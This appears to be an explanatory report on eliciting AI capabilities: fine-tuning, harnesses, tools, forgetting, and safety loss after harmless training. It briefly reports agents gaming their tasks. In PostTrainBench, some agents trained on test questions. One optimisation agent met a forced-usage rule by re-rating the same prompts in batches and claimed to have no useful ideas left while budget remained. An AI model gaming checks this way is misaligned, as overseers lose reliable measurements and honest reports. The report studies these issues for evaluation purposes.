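The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming. Wei and colleagues tested it on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students and used 54 others for development. They allowed no help from people or stronger models, so the agent could improve only by using its own attempts and knowing whether each had succeeded. The original agent solved 58% of the tasks in one attempt. The 40% improvement is relative to that score, so the score rose by about 23 percentage points, to 81% or a little more.

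Wei and colleagues tried five changes, only one of which was fine-tuning. They collected 33 successful attempts on the development tasks and trained the model on them. An appendix counts how many of the 36 test tasks the agent still failed on average:

| Change to the agent | Failed before, in one attempt | Failed after | Attempts allowed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 passes through the examples | 16.2 | 16.8 | 1 |
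| Fine-tuning, 10 passes | 16.2 | 16.6 | 1 |
| Up to 30 steps per attempt instead of 20 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 1 |
| A harness that the model redesigned, second version | 16.2 | 13.2 | 1 |
| Repeated attempts | 15.1 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Repeated attempts, with the model revising its instructions after each failure | 16.2 | 6.7 | 10 |

Almost all of the large gain came from repeated attempts. Revising the instructions between attempts worked best, but after ten attempts it was only about a third of a task ahead of plain repetition. Fine-tuning made no useful difference in these counts. Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues report that the model with five passes of training consistently beat the original, so fine-tuning may have helped slightly. It also took 7.1 of the eight hours, leaving little time for repeated attempts.

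Longer fine-tuning also made the agent more repetitive. After ten passes, it got stuck repeating the same action on twice as many tasks (1.8 instead of 0.9). Its attempts had become more alike, which reduces the benefit of making several. An evaluator who measured only the first attempt would miss this effect.

This largely removes the conflict with OpenAI's result. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, before and after the training, so its starting score already included most of the gain that Wei and colleagues measured. One group used high-school exercises and the other used professional ones, but both found that fine-tuning on hacking exercises added little to a model that had already been through extensive post-training.

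Neither experiment rules out larger gains from better training. Wei and colleagues used 33 examples and no reinforcement learning, and they chose a small budget to show how few resources an attacker could use to improve the agent. Their result also depends on being able to retry after a failure. Someone examining a program on their own computer can retry, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. The single-attempt rows of the table are the relevant ones for cases like the login page.

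### The distance between a base model and its finished version

Extra training had little effect on these two models, but they had already gained most of the benefit of post-training, so the result does not show that fine-tuning is weak in general. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how large that benefit can be. It compared four small open-weight base models, which had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and had only been through pre-training, with the instruction-tuned versions released by their developers.

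They also asked AI agents to do the post-training. Each agent received a base model, one benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on a single H100. The table gives average percentages across the four models. Its last column is for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful agent in the March 2026 paper.

| Benchmark | Base model, standard format | Base model shown examples | Developer's instruction-tuned version | Base model trained by Claude Opus 4.6 |
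|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 51.1 | 23.2 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 75.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 | 41.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 24.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 | 25.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 | 5.0 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench, easy part) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 18.8 |
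| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 70.2 | 7.8 |

The first and third columns differ by 43.6 points on the weighted average, which gives more weight to benchmarks where instruction tuning helped least. With equal weights, the difference would be about 52 points. An evaluator who tested one of these base models in the standard format and treated the score as an upper limit would badly underestimate the finished product.

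Some of this gap is due to answer format. The base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so a lack of scientific knowledge alone can't explain the result. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because the scoring program does not recognise the form of their answers. Showing the models examples, in a plainer prompt format, raised the average to 18.1, about a quarter of the total improvement, without changing any weights.

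It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of the other three quarters came from revealing existing skill and how much from teaching new skill. Function calling is the most puzzling case. The model has to write a request to a piece of software with exactly the right syntax and values. Examples in the prompt hardly helped, but ten hours of training raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9%. Ten hours seems very little time to learn a complex skill from nothing, but it may be enough to learn a strict format that lets the model use abilities it already had.

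Training a model for one benchmark could produce a higher score on it than the developer's own version achieved. An agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max optimised Google's Gemma-3-4B solely for a function-calling benchmark and raised its score to 89%. Google's instruction-tuned release, which was trained as a general assistant, scored 67%. A test of the official release would therefore have underestimated the score that specialised training could reach with the same base model in ten hours.

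This result needs some caution because agents sometimes trained on the test questions. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for such runs and gave the ones it found the base model's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had trained on test questions repeatedly for the function-calling benchmark, whose published "train" portion contains them. The check may have missed some cases. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to find its limits has to keep the test tasks out of the training data, or the score will rise without any gain in ability.

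### What a failed attempt says about an upper bound

If fine-tuning takes Alder past 40%, the developer's claim is false, whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. If the score stops at 28%, that is good evidence that people with similar data, methods and computing power would not get past 40% either. To extend the claim to everyone else, the developer needs some reason to think that better training would not have raised the score much further.

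Password-locked models can provide part of that reason. The developer could hide some of Alder's hacking skill behind a password, apply the same training without the password and see how much of the skill returns. If most of it stays hidden, there is little reason to trust the 28%. If nearly all of it returns, the training can at least recover abilities that are fairly easy to bring out. The check does not cover abilities the model would have to learn.

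The starting score also matters, because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. Alder already solves a fifth of its tasks, so it would produce plenty. A model that solves none would produce almost no successes, and a failed run would then be weak evidence that training can't raise the score. This is a reason for caution about the cyber ranges in OpenAI's study. OpenAI did not train on the ranges themselves, but scores of 0% would have made that difficult. Using good demonstrations, or a series of easier tasks leading up to the hard ones, would make the test more convincing.

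The developer also needs to test the new weights with changes to the harness, such as more attempts. Giving Wei and colleagues' agent ten attempts at each task cut its failures by more than half. A fine-tuned Alder that solves 28% of tasks in one attempt would solve 64%, far above the threshold, if ten attempts halved its failures. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can limit some of these changes, for example by restricting who may fine-tune it. OpenAI can't do this for gpt-oss because the weights are public, so the company's conclusion has to hold for training methods and harnesses that people invent long after the release.

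## Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning and what it damages

Most people fine-tune a model for a particular use rather than to find its limits. A law firm may train one on contracts, or a hospital on medical questions, and both want everything else to stay the same. But the training can lower performance on other tasks and change how often the model refuses unsafe requests.

### Why training on one task can harm another

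Later training can make a model lose earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. A language model uses many of the same weights for different tasks, and each training example shifts many weights slightly in the direction that makes the desired answer more likely. If an example about contracts raises a weight that has to be low for a history question, the model may learn the contract answer and lose the history answer.

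An experiment in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers trained language models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. The models learned new answers but lost some old ones, mostly on the questions that pulled the weights most strongly in the opposite direction to the new ones.

A model that stops answering a question may still have the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work that restored lost abilities with a different prompt or a little training on a few old examples. This matters little to a customer who keeps sending the usual prompts, but a great deal for an upper-bound claim, because a dangerous skill that seems to have disappeared may come back as easily as the skills in the password-locked models.

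### What an unchanged average can hide

Suppose that a model solves 60 of 100 tasks before a law firm fine-tunes it and 60 afterwards. It may have solved the same 60 both times. It may also have lost 10 and gained 10 others, so that it solved 50 tasks both times and failed 30 both times. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for the change in the score, in percentage points:

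Δ = 100 × (*G* − *L*) / *N*

Here *G* is the number of tasks gained, *L* the number lost and *N* the number in the test. If the model gains 10 tasks and loses 10, Δ is zero even though it has lost a sixth of the tasks it used to solve. Calculating that fraction requires the results for each task, not just the two scores.

After this training, the model still solves at least 60% of such tasks, but a claim that it can do a particular task may now be false. The ten gains also matter, because a developer may have relied on the model being unable to do one of those tasks.

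Real models show this pattern. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers continued a model's pre-training on newer text and retested it on true-or-false questions about earlier events. Average scores stayed flat or rose, but even the models that learned most readily changed 9–16% of their previously correct answers to wrong ones. Across configurations, models lost about six correct answers for every ten they gained. Some of these changes may be luck, since a model that doesn't know the answer still has an even chance of getting it right.

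### CapTrack: drift beyond factual knowledge

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for damage that tests of knowledge miss. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them on legal or medical material mixed with general examples. They then compared each model with its original version on 30 benchmarks.

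The experiments used two training methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce 60,000 example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from 126,000 pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Some models received DPO after instruction fine-tuning.

Instruction fine-tuning caused the most drift. The table gives the average change for each family as a percentage of the original model's score, so a 10% fall would lower a score from 50 to 45.

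| After instruction fine-tuning | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| How much of the relevant information answers cover | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting, such as bullets and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming. Performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models. Tool use and work with long documents were mostly stable, although the Llama models lost 7.2% on tool use and 16.6% on keeping track of a conversation over several turns.

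DPO did much less damage, though performance in other languages still fell by about 9%. It also repaired some of the harm when applied after instruction fine-tuning, reducing the Llama models' decline in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. The comparison between the methods is imperfect because each used different data, but the same pattern appeared with legal, medical and general data.

The usual knowledge tests would have missed some of the largest changes. After legal fine-tuning, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test. Its performance in languages other than English fell by 16.4%, which English-only testing would not have detected.

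Some of the drift may be harmless or even welcome. A lawyer, for example, may prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points. The Gemma models' compliance with tasks that lacked necessary information fell by 54.9% because they refused more often, and refusing to guess can be the right response. Thede and colleagues accept that whether a change is harmful depends on the use. It is harder to see the falls in mathematics and multilingual performance as harmless.

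Thede and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage in the medium-sized models. Replacing the legal examples with general ones gave mixed results, so the specialised subject was not the main cause. They then tried averaging the new weights with the old ones and, separately, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions. Both methods reduced forgetting but lost some of the improvement in legal work. All the models used the same training settings, so a developer who tuned the settings for one model might find a better compromise.

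### Forgetting counted question by question

CapTrack covers many kinds of behaviour, but it compares average scores, so gains and losses within a benchmark can cancel out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) counted gains and losses separately. It compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after a stage of training, on about 100 small benchmarks. Most of the models were public releases, so the results describe training that developers use in practice.

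After correcting for guessing, they call a loss low if it affects less than 10% of the questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. They use the same scale for gains.

| Kind of training | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on code or mathematics | low to moderate | low |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | low to moderate | moderate, especially in mathematics |
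| Reasoning training of a base model | mostly low | moderate to high in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, with little data | low | low, except in mathematics |
| The same, with a lot of data | varies widely | varies widely |

These losses are smaller than much of the earlier research on forgetting would suggest, but larger than a comparison of averages shows. For models specialised in programming, some losses that looked low in the averages were moderate when Harmon and colleagues counted individual questions.

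Losses were generally low, and the exceptions were mostly in culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training of base models caused high losses in culture, but that category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on recommending films. These are too few to conclude that reasoning training erases cultural knowledge in general.

For a firm adapting a finished model, the most useful comparison is between narrow and mixed training data. Reasoning models trained only on one or two subjects, such as mathematics or code, had moderate to high losses in most other areas, while models trained on a mixture lost less and gained more. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This finding doesn't contradict the CapTrack result, because DPO is a different method and the two studies used different data. Harmon and colleagues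 usually found less forgetting in larger models, whereas Thede and colleagues found no consistent trend with size.

Some apparent forgetting came from the format of the answers. When Harmon and colleagues tested programming models with a plain chat prompt, the models often put the correct answer inside a piece of code, where the scoring program missed it. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when Harmon and colleagues showed the models examples of the expected format. They also had another language model extract the answers, which reduced the losses of one outlier, a Qwen mathematics model, but left the overall trends unchanged.

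### Safety scores after harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) cites studies that found this in several families of open-weight models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how precisely researchers can measure the effect.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used existing versions of both datasets that leave out safety-related questions, and randomly sampled Alpaca to match Dolly's 14,624 examples. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved and tested the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 fine-tuned versions. They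 tested each version on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and used a separate language model to judge how many requests it fulfilled.

In every combination of model and dataset, the model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after training. The size of the increase depended on details that most people would ignore, such as the random seed. Two versions of the Llama model that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through Dolly. A researcher who trained only one version with a safety technique and one without could easily have credited a gap that large to the technique.

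Fraser and colleagues then tested whether training itself caused the damage. They kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones written by the Llama model, and trained another 50 versions. These fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than the versions trained on human answers, and only slightly more than the original model by the end. New content or a new style in the answers therefore seems to cause most of the damage.

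OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own protections during or after the training, so this result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone would do.

A count of fulfilled requests also does not measure how harmful the answers are. When asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled.

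#### When incoherence looks like danger

Three of the same researchers looked more closely at such errors in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The study used LoRA to train two Llama models and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets. Each version was given 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks and tested for improvement at its training task. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged harmful. The fine-tuned figures are for the version that was most accurate on its task.

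| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Training on single-letter answers to multiple-choice science questions led the Qwen models to give similar answers to requests for dangerous help. Llama Guard judged many of these letters unsafe, which made the models seem far more dangerous, although a single letter is unlikely to help anyone commit a crime. The smaller Qwen model's low rate of unsafe answers after true-or-false training is also somewhat doubtful, since one-word answers are not evidence of good judgement.

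Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here GPT-2, and high values can reveal incoherent answers. The researchers didn't find incoherence everywhere. Most of the other changes in the table are small, and a change of one or two points in 1,840 answers is close to what chance could produce.

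The choice of benchmark or judge could reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often on another set of unsafe requests. As the smallest Llama model was trained longer on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful answers, while the SORRY-Bench judge recorded compliance with more requests.

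The two studies seem to disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that safety stayed at its reduced level or got worse, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it usually recovered after the first two passes. This may be because Fraser and colleagues counted compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful content. A model can comply more often and still produce less harmful content, especially if it is too weak to give useful answers.

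#### Evidence from matched controls and released models

Other evidence also suggests that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always make a model unsafe. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied how training on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, can cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they made a harmless control with the same prompts but good answers. Across eight open-weight models, training on these controls caused almost no overall change in the measured misbehaviour, which included deception and dangerous advice.

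They trained for one pass with smaller weight updates than Fraser and colleagues used, and excluded incoherent answers. Light fine-tuning may therefore do little harm. But the overall figure combines eight kinds of misbehaviour, so a small increase in one and a decrease in another could cancel out.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared released medical models with the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A hospital therefore can't tell whether fine-tuning made a model more or less safe just from knowing that the training data were medical.

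### Whether the drift is only noise

Much of this drift could be noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 47 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses the other 53, each with four options. It guesses about 13 correctly and scores 60. If it takes the same test again and guesses afresh, it will get about 10 of those 13 wrong and about 10 of the other 40 right. These are the same gains and losses as in the law firm's example, but without any training.

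Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the losses due to guessing. For a test with *k* options, it is

(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

where *a* is the share of correct answers before training and *b* the share after. With both at 0.6 and four options, this gives 5.3 questions in 100, only about half of the 10 in the example. The formula falls short because it treats the questions a model knows after training as unrelated to those it knew before. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, which reduces the number of accidental changes, so the error may be smaller in practice.

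Their second check is more convincing. They ran each test at least three times and counted a loss only when two runs of the original model were right and two runs of the trained model were wrong. In the guessing example, this rule would reduce the false losses from ten to about two. The overall trends were the same under this rule, so guessing is unlikely to explain them. Guessing could explain much more of the 9–16% of answers that changed in the true-or-false test, where a guess is right half the time.

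For CapTrack, Thede and colleagues averaged three runs of each evaluation. This reduces the noise in the answers but doesn't show how much a model would differ if they trained it again. The two Llama versions that scored 73% and 82% differed only in their seed, which changed the score by about 12% in relative terms. This is a reason to doubt changes of a few per cent in CapTrack, including the Qwen model's small gains in knowledge and instruction-following. A different seed is unlikely to explain why answers became more than 35% shorter in two families of models.

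The experiments by Fraser and colleagues give stronger evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Compliance with unsafe requests rose in all four combinations of open-weight model and dataset, with five training runs for each. The same training procedure had much less effect when the model was trained on its own answers, and random variation would not produce such a consistent difference between the two sets of answers. But the results cover two small models and one benchmark, so they can't support a precise estimate for any other model.

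Llama Guard misjudged the Qwen models' single-letter answers, which made their harmfulness scores wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the mistake by reading what the models had written. More runs would not have corrected the scores, because Llama Guard would have misjudged these answers every time.

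## Experiments that change the tools and harness but not the model

A model's score can also change when its weights stay the same. In the experiments below, the same model attempts the same tasks with different tools or a different harness. Some found no measurable difference between two harnesses, while others found that a new tool nearly tripled the score.

### What a harness does in one step

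Suppose that an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The harness runs a loop of five steps:

1. It assembles the context, which contains the instructions, the task and a record of the earlier steps.
2. It adds descriptions of the tools that the model may request, such as one for reading files.
3. It sends all this to the model, finds the tool request in the reply and carries it out.
4. It adds the output to the record, often after shortening it.
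5. It checks whether the run should end, either because the model has submitted an answer or because it has used up its steps, time or tokens. If not, the loop starts again.

Every stage can lower the score. If the harness cuts a test report off after 100 lines and the error message is on line 140, the model never receives it. The model is more likely to pick the wrong tool from a long list of similar ones, and a request with a misplaced bracket may fail. If a task needs 25 steps, a limit of 20 ends the run before the model can finish.

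Good harness design can raise scores at the same stages. Goose, a harness for programming, puts a list of the project's files into the context at the start, so the model doesn't have to use steps to find them. Another harness, OpenHands-SDK, has explicit steps for checking the work. The interface through which the harness calls the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* cites the Chinese company MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

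### What a code tool adds

A code tool lets the model write a program, run it and read the result. One benefit is exact calculation. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. A computer running a correct program doesn't make these errors.

Writing a program might also help simply because it forces the model to set out its method precisely. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two effects. They gave six models 1,113 problems of 40 kinds, including arithmetic, sorting and finding paths through networks. The models answered each problem in three ways:

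| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in words | 17.2% |
| The model writes a program and works out its result without running it | 17.4% |
| Python runs the same program | 48.8% |

Writing the program made almost no difference, but running it added 31.5 percentage points. On 33.1% of attempts, running the program in Python gave the right answer where the model had failed to work it out, and the reverse happened on 1.6%. The advantage grew as the problems got harder, as one would expect if errors accumulate over many steps.

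Most of the six models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o-mini. Tong and colleagues say that a smaller test with leading models gave generally similar results. But they chose problems that a short program can solve completely, which is the best case for a code tool.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook calculations from atmospheric science, once with code and once without. By contrast with the previous result, the two scores were within about three points of each other for models that could program competently. The best model, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on, scored 97.6% with code, so there was little room for the tool to improve results. Also, answers within 5% of the true value counted as correct, so small arithmetic errors would not have lowered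 the scores.

Code did help with some of the longer calculations. In one kind of problem, the size of a particle depends on a correction that depends on the size, so the solver has to start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing. Models working in words often stopped after one round, while a program could keep going until the answer was stable. Working in words also took about 1.5 times as many tokens as using code, and on three problems the answer ran past the output limit.

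Two models fine-tuned for climate science scored between 0.8% and 3.1% when they had to use code, and did better in words. Ran and colleagues therefore attribute part of the low scores to weak programming. A harness that requires models to use a code tool can lower their scores.

A code tool also lets the model check a draft answer. An agent fixing a bug can run its proposed fix, read the error message and try again. *VerlTool*, a 2025 system for training models to use tools, includes a Python tool for verifying intermediate results in mathematics. The experiment by Tong and colleagues leaves this benefit out, because Python's output was the final answer and the model could not revise it. The experiment's 31.5 points could therefore understate how much a code tool adds when an agent can test its work as it goes.

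A code tool can also replace a long series of other tool calls. *E-Bench* (2026) tested models on tasks that require several tools, with and without the ability to run code. On tasks where a model always used code when it could, one block of code replaced many separate requests, and the average score often rose. On tasks where the model never used code, scores and costs hardly changed, most clearly for the three models with enough tasks in every group. This second result is a useful check because an unused tool should make little difference.

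*From Proof to Program* (2025) used an AI judge to select competition problems where Python would be useful but not enough to solve them. The judge selected 1,448 of the 2,569 problems from one large collection. The paper also examines how access to the tool can induce reasoning errors. Because of these errors, a correct final answer does not prove that the model reasoned soundly.

### How far a different harness moves the score

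Replacing a whole harness usually changes several things at once, including the instructions, the tools and the order of work. Starace compared three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The experiment used five models, 53 questions from the easier Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts planned for each combination of model, harness and question.

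In the first harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the same model fills all three roles. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses.

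| Model | Level 1, without faulty attempts | Level 2, without faulty attempts | Level 2, counting faulty attempts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The faulty attempts failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the testing software could not read. They were concentrated in Opus and Sonnet runs with the two planning harnesses. The 28-point gap for Opus, between 84% and 56%, excludes these attempts, and counting them as wrong halves it.

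It is hard to choose between the two figures. The fault had nothing to do with Opus's capability, so counting the affected attempts as failures is too harsh. But the fault came from a tool for fetching web pages, and questions that need that tool may be harder than the rest, so excluding those attempts could make the planning harnesses look better than they are.

The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser instead of the other two harnesses' search tool, and it had no text editor, so the 28 points include the effect of the tools. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. On Level 2, Gemini scored 75.2% with three roles and 86.0% when it planned first. On Level 1, GPT-5.5 scored 84.3% and 84.9% respectively. The order of work can evidently affect one model's score much more than another's.

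Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. That was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 3 for Opus, the largest. But on the harder questions, Opus had the biggest gap of all. This may be because Opus already answered most of the easy questions in any harness and had room to improve only on the hard ones.

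The paper concludes that the elicitation gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". The evidence supports this claim, but not the stronger claim that the gap grows. The score of GPT-5.5, also a leading model, moved by only a few points. All five models ran with their reasoning mode off, so a harness that prompted them to plan may have led to thinking they would have done unprompted with that mode on.

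Epoch AI takes the more common view that harnesses affect weaker models most. It reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. But this evidence covers only two models on one benchmark, compared with Starace's five models, and both findings may be right for the tasks they tested.

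OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026 because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that the test material had appeared in models' training data. A model that has memorized the fix for a bug depends less on its harness, so the gaps between harnesses might be wider on bugs that are new to the model.

#### Similar scores at very different cost

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. They drew 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work such as repairing programs and training small models. Two models attempted every task in each of three open-source harnesses, with nearly the same instructions and a 15-minute limit.

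| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in the share of tasks solved is 8 percentage points (four tasks), with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks for four of the six combinations, which would make the largest difference 10 points.

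The token counts include failed attempts, which a user would also pay for. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per success as Goose. The agents took a similar number of turns in both, so the difference comes from the number of tokens per turn.

The real gap may be narrower than this. With Qwen, Goose's figure works out at about 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness normally resends the whole record of the run to the model at every turn, and 750 tokens would hardly hold the instructions. The harnesses may count repeated text differently. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes, although they regard the 40-fold ratio as robust.

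Similar overall scores can also hide differences between kinds of task. On the eight tasks that asked for a new program, agents succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts (69%) in OpenHands-SDK and 6 of 16 (38%) in each of the other two harnesses, though chance could explain much of this difference. The failures also differed, with runs in OpenHands-SDK more often ending in a wrong solution that the agent had accepted and runs in OpenCode more often hitting the time limit. A user who can't easily check the work might prefer a timeout to a wrong solution, even at the same score.

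### Getting an agent to keep trying

Part of a harness's effect comes from how long the agent works before it gives up. In June 2026, researchers roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on one kind of optimisation task by changing only its instructions and harness. The agent had to write a prompt that made a smaller model write poems, and its score depended on how highly a hidden judge rated them. The agent could request a limited number of ratings to learn what the judge rated highly.

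The researchers added a few sentences to the instructions. These told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and gave general advice, such as trying very different ideas before settling on one. They also changed the harness so that submitting an answer started a fresh copy of the agent, with a summary of the work so far and access to all the earlier results, instead of ending the run.

Both changes addressed the agent's tendency to settle too early. Given a large allowance of ratings, the original agent stopped with most of them unused. Forcing it to continue worked poorly. When the harness blocked the agent from finishing until it had used 95% of its ratings, it used them up by having the same prompts re-rated in large batches. When the harness repeatedly prompted it to work harder, it usually replied that it had run out of useful ideas, often with more than half of its ratings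 left.

Telling the agent that the task was achievable had a surprisingly large effect. With a medium allowance, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale. This gave the agent real information that someone working on an unsolved problem would not have, but the agent still had to discover the judge's taste. By the definition of Greenblatt and colleagues, this is a reasonable prompt, and the models had an ability that the original test failed to bring out.

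The same thing could happen to Alder. If it abandons hard hacking tasks after a few failures, a score of 20% partly measures how soon it stops. Alder might not improve by the same amount, because writing poems for a hidden judge is an unusual task and hacking gives different feedback.

### When more tools make an agent worse

Products tend to gain tools over time, which gives the model more to choose from. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can still do its old tasks as tools are added. They took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one covering office work and the other, Agents' Last Exam, covering varied professional tasks. They released tools in three to six stages, starting with the ones that most tasks needed. At every stage, the agent faced the new tasks and all the earlier ones.

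They did the same with skills, which are written procedures that an agent can look up, and with helper agents, which each handle one kind of work for a lead agent. They removed nothing, so the agent still had every tool that had been enough to solve a task. The agent also started each stage with no memory of the previous one. Any change in its results on old tasks therefore came from the larger harness or from chance.

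The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-5 completed. "Exact" means the agent had only what the task needed, and "full" means it had everything released so far. The last column shows the largest fall in performance on earlier tasks, relative to the original level.

| What the harness gained | Office work, exact | Office work, full | Last Exam, exact | Last Exam, full | Largest fall on earlier tasks |
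|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0% | 30.2% | 11.6% | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| Skills | 18.9% | 18.9% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Helper agents | 6.5% | 8.8% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 34.7% |

Agents did better on office work with the full set of tools than with the exact set, though they used nearly three times as many tokens. This is compatible with the fall on earlier tasks because the two figures come from different comparisons. A few tools beyond the strict minimum may help an agent look things up or check its work, but performance can still fall as the list grows from dozens of tools to hundreds. As with fine-tuning, the average score can rise even when some abilities are lost.

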